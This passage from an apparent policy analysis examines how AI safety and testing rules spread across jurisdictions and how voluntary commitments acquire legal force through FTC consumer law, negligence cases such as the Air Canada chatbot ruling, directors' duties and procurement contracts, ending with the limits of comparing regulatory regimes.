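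### When one standard applies everywhere

A firm may instead apply the strictest rule to all its customers. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. Running a separate system for each country can cost more than giving everyone the same rights.

The same reasoning applies to testing a frontier model. If Google tests a model for manipulation because of the EU's code of practice, it has also tested the model that people use in Japan. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its general safety framework rather than to a separate European one. Japanese users may therefore benefit from tests that no Japanese rule requires.

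Firms are less likely to apply a rule outside the places that require it when they can easily separate customers by location. OpenAI offered its form for objecting to the use of personal data only in Europe, and xAI blocked some of Grok's image features only where they were illegal. This suggests that binding rules on testing a model will spread further than rules on user settings or access. They may still not change how a retailer tests its chatbot, since the retailer tests it against its own refund policy and may have no European customers.

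Overlap between voluntary and binding rules makes it harder to tell which one a firm is following. Clifford Chance notes that the guidelines Japan issued under its AI Promotion Act resemble parts of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, safety and information for users. If a Japanese company sells hiring software in both markets and sets up one process to satisfy both sets of rules, it can truthfully name either set as the reason for that process.

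### How voluntary promises acquire legal force

Other laws, most directly consumer law, can attach a penalty to soft law. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct. Suppose a company falsely states on its website that it tests every chatbot for dangerous advice before release. If the statement matters to customers, the FTC can treat it as deceptive even though no law required the tests.

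The FTC has already used this power against companies that failed to test their AI. It alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled, and the FTC finalized the order in February 2025. The FTC also alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to identify shoplifters without checking its accuracy before or after deployment. In December 2023, Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for security. The Rite Aid case relied mainly on the ban on unfair conduct, so the FTC can act against a company for not testing even if the company never promised to. But both cases settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's claims.

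The FTC's 2026 investigations could extend this approach to the leading developers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one day after both signed the voluntary White House accord. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public.

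The FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, Curi reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026). The agency wanted internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). With such records, officials could compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew, which outsiders can't do by reading only the company's safety framework.

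An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI shows how such a comparison might work. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the agency asked for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' accuracy and abilities. It also asked what the company had told people about risks and requested any research into what consumers understood.

In September 2025, the FTC asked chatbot companies how they tested for negative effects, as part of an inquiry into safeguards for children. The agency can compel companies to answer such questions (Mintz, 2025) without alleging any wrongdoing, whereas Japanese officials investigating under the AI Promotion Act could only request information.

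None of this is a court ruling that a voluntary safety commitment is enforceable. The FTC has proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI, but it concerns companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The proposal mentions both implicit and explicit claims about what an AI system is suitable for. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to safety, a company might be liable for creating a misleading impression even if it made no precise promise.

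Consumer law can also discourage companies from making promises. A detailed testing policy gives the FTC claims to check, so a company that publishes one is easier to accuse of deception than a company that publishes nothing. California's SB 53 has a similar drawback, but it at least requires large developers to have a framework.

#### Negligence and directors' duties

Negligence law can also require a firm to pay compensation if it fails to take reasonable care. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement discounts. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Canada had a voluntary code for generative AI but no general AI law, and the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law without relying on the code.

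This is close to the example of a retailer whose chatbot promises refunds that the company doesn't offer. The award was only about C$800, so the retailer might decide that compensating a customer occasionally is cheaper than testing the chatbot. It would probably decide differently if the chatbot misled thousands of customers, or if customers could sue as a group.

A Japanese court could go further and use the AI Guidelines for Business as evidence of what a careful firm does. The retailer would then have a legal reason to follow them, though this effect is only a prediction.

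The same is true of directors' duties. In a 2000 case about Daiwa Bank, an Osaka court held that directors must ensure their company has a system for managing risk. That duty could plausibly cover AI, but Clifford Chance cites no case to support its prediction that following the government's guidelines would help directors. Large companies with in-house lawyers are the most likely to act on such a prediction, and a small firm may never hear of it.

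#### Contracts and government purchasing

A customer can make a guideline binding by writing it into a contract. For example, a ministry could buy a chatbot on condition that the supplier tests it for false answers and reports incidents within a week. If the supplier broke these conditions, the ministry could withhold payment or cancel, depending on the terms. Japan's guidelines for government purchases of generative AI make such conditions more likely.

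This route probably has a wider effect than the courts, because a supplier has to respond before it gets the contract. But it seems to be rare in Japan, where only one respondent to the communications ministry's 2024 survey had cited the AI guidelines in an outside agreement. There is no well-known decision on a supplier's failure to follow an AI guideline in a contract. Ordinary contract law would apply, so the legal effect of a precise clause is fairly predictable. A clause that only requires the supplier to "respect" the guidelines would be much harder to enforce, because firms can satisfy them in many ways.

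### What these comparisons cannot separate

Firms prepare for laws before the laws take effect. In McKinsey's latest survey, 43% of organisations named the EU's AI Act as an influence, although its rules for high-risk AI were not yet in force. A study that compared firms just before and just after a law's start date would miss any tests they had introduced early. Researchers may also attribute these tests to voluntary guidelines if firms follow the guidelines to prepare for a law.

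Binding rules also affect firms in countries that don't have them. Suppose 40% of hiring-software suppliers in both Europe and Japan test for bias. A European law then raises the share to 70% in Europe, and to 55% in Japan because some Japanese suppliers also sell in Europe. Comparing the two markets would put the law's effect at 15 points, half its true effect in Europe. It would also make Japan's guidelines look more effective than they were.

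Countries don't choose their rules at random either. Japan's government avoided strict obligations partly because it wanted to encourage AI in a country where firms had been slow to adopt it. Firms that use little AI have less to test. If Japanese firms test less than European ones, the cause could be the lack of a binding rule, the lower use of AI, or both. In Europe, public concern about privacy may have produced both stricter laws and more demanding customers.

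The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules offers a better test, because it changed the deadline without changing firms' products or customers. Researchers could check whether suppliers of hiring software spent less on testing after they learned of the delay, and compare them with similar suppliers that don't sell in Europe. If only the suppliers that sell in Europe cut back, the approaching law had probably been driving their testing. If they kept testing at the same rate, customers or existing discrimination laws were probably more important.
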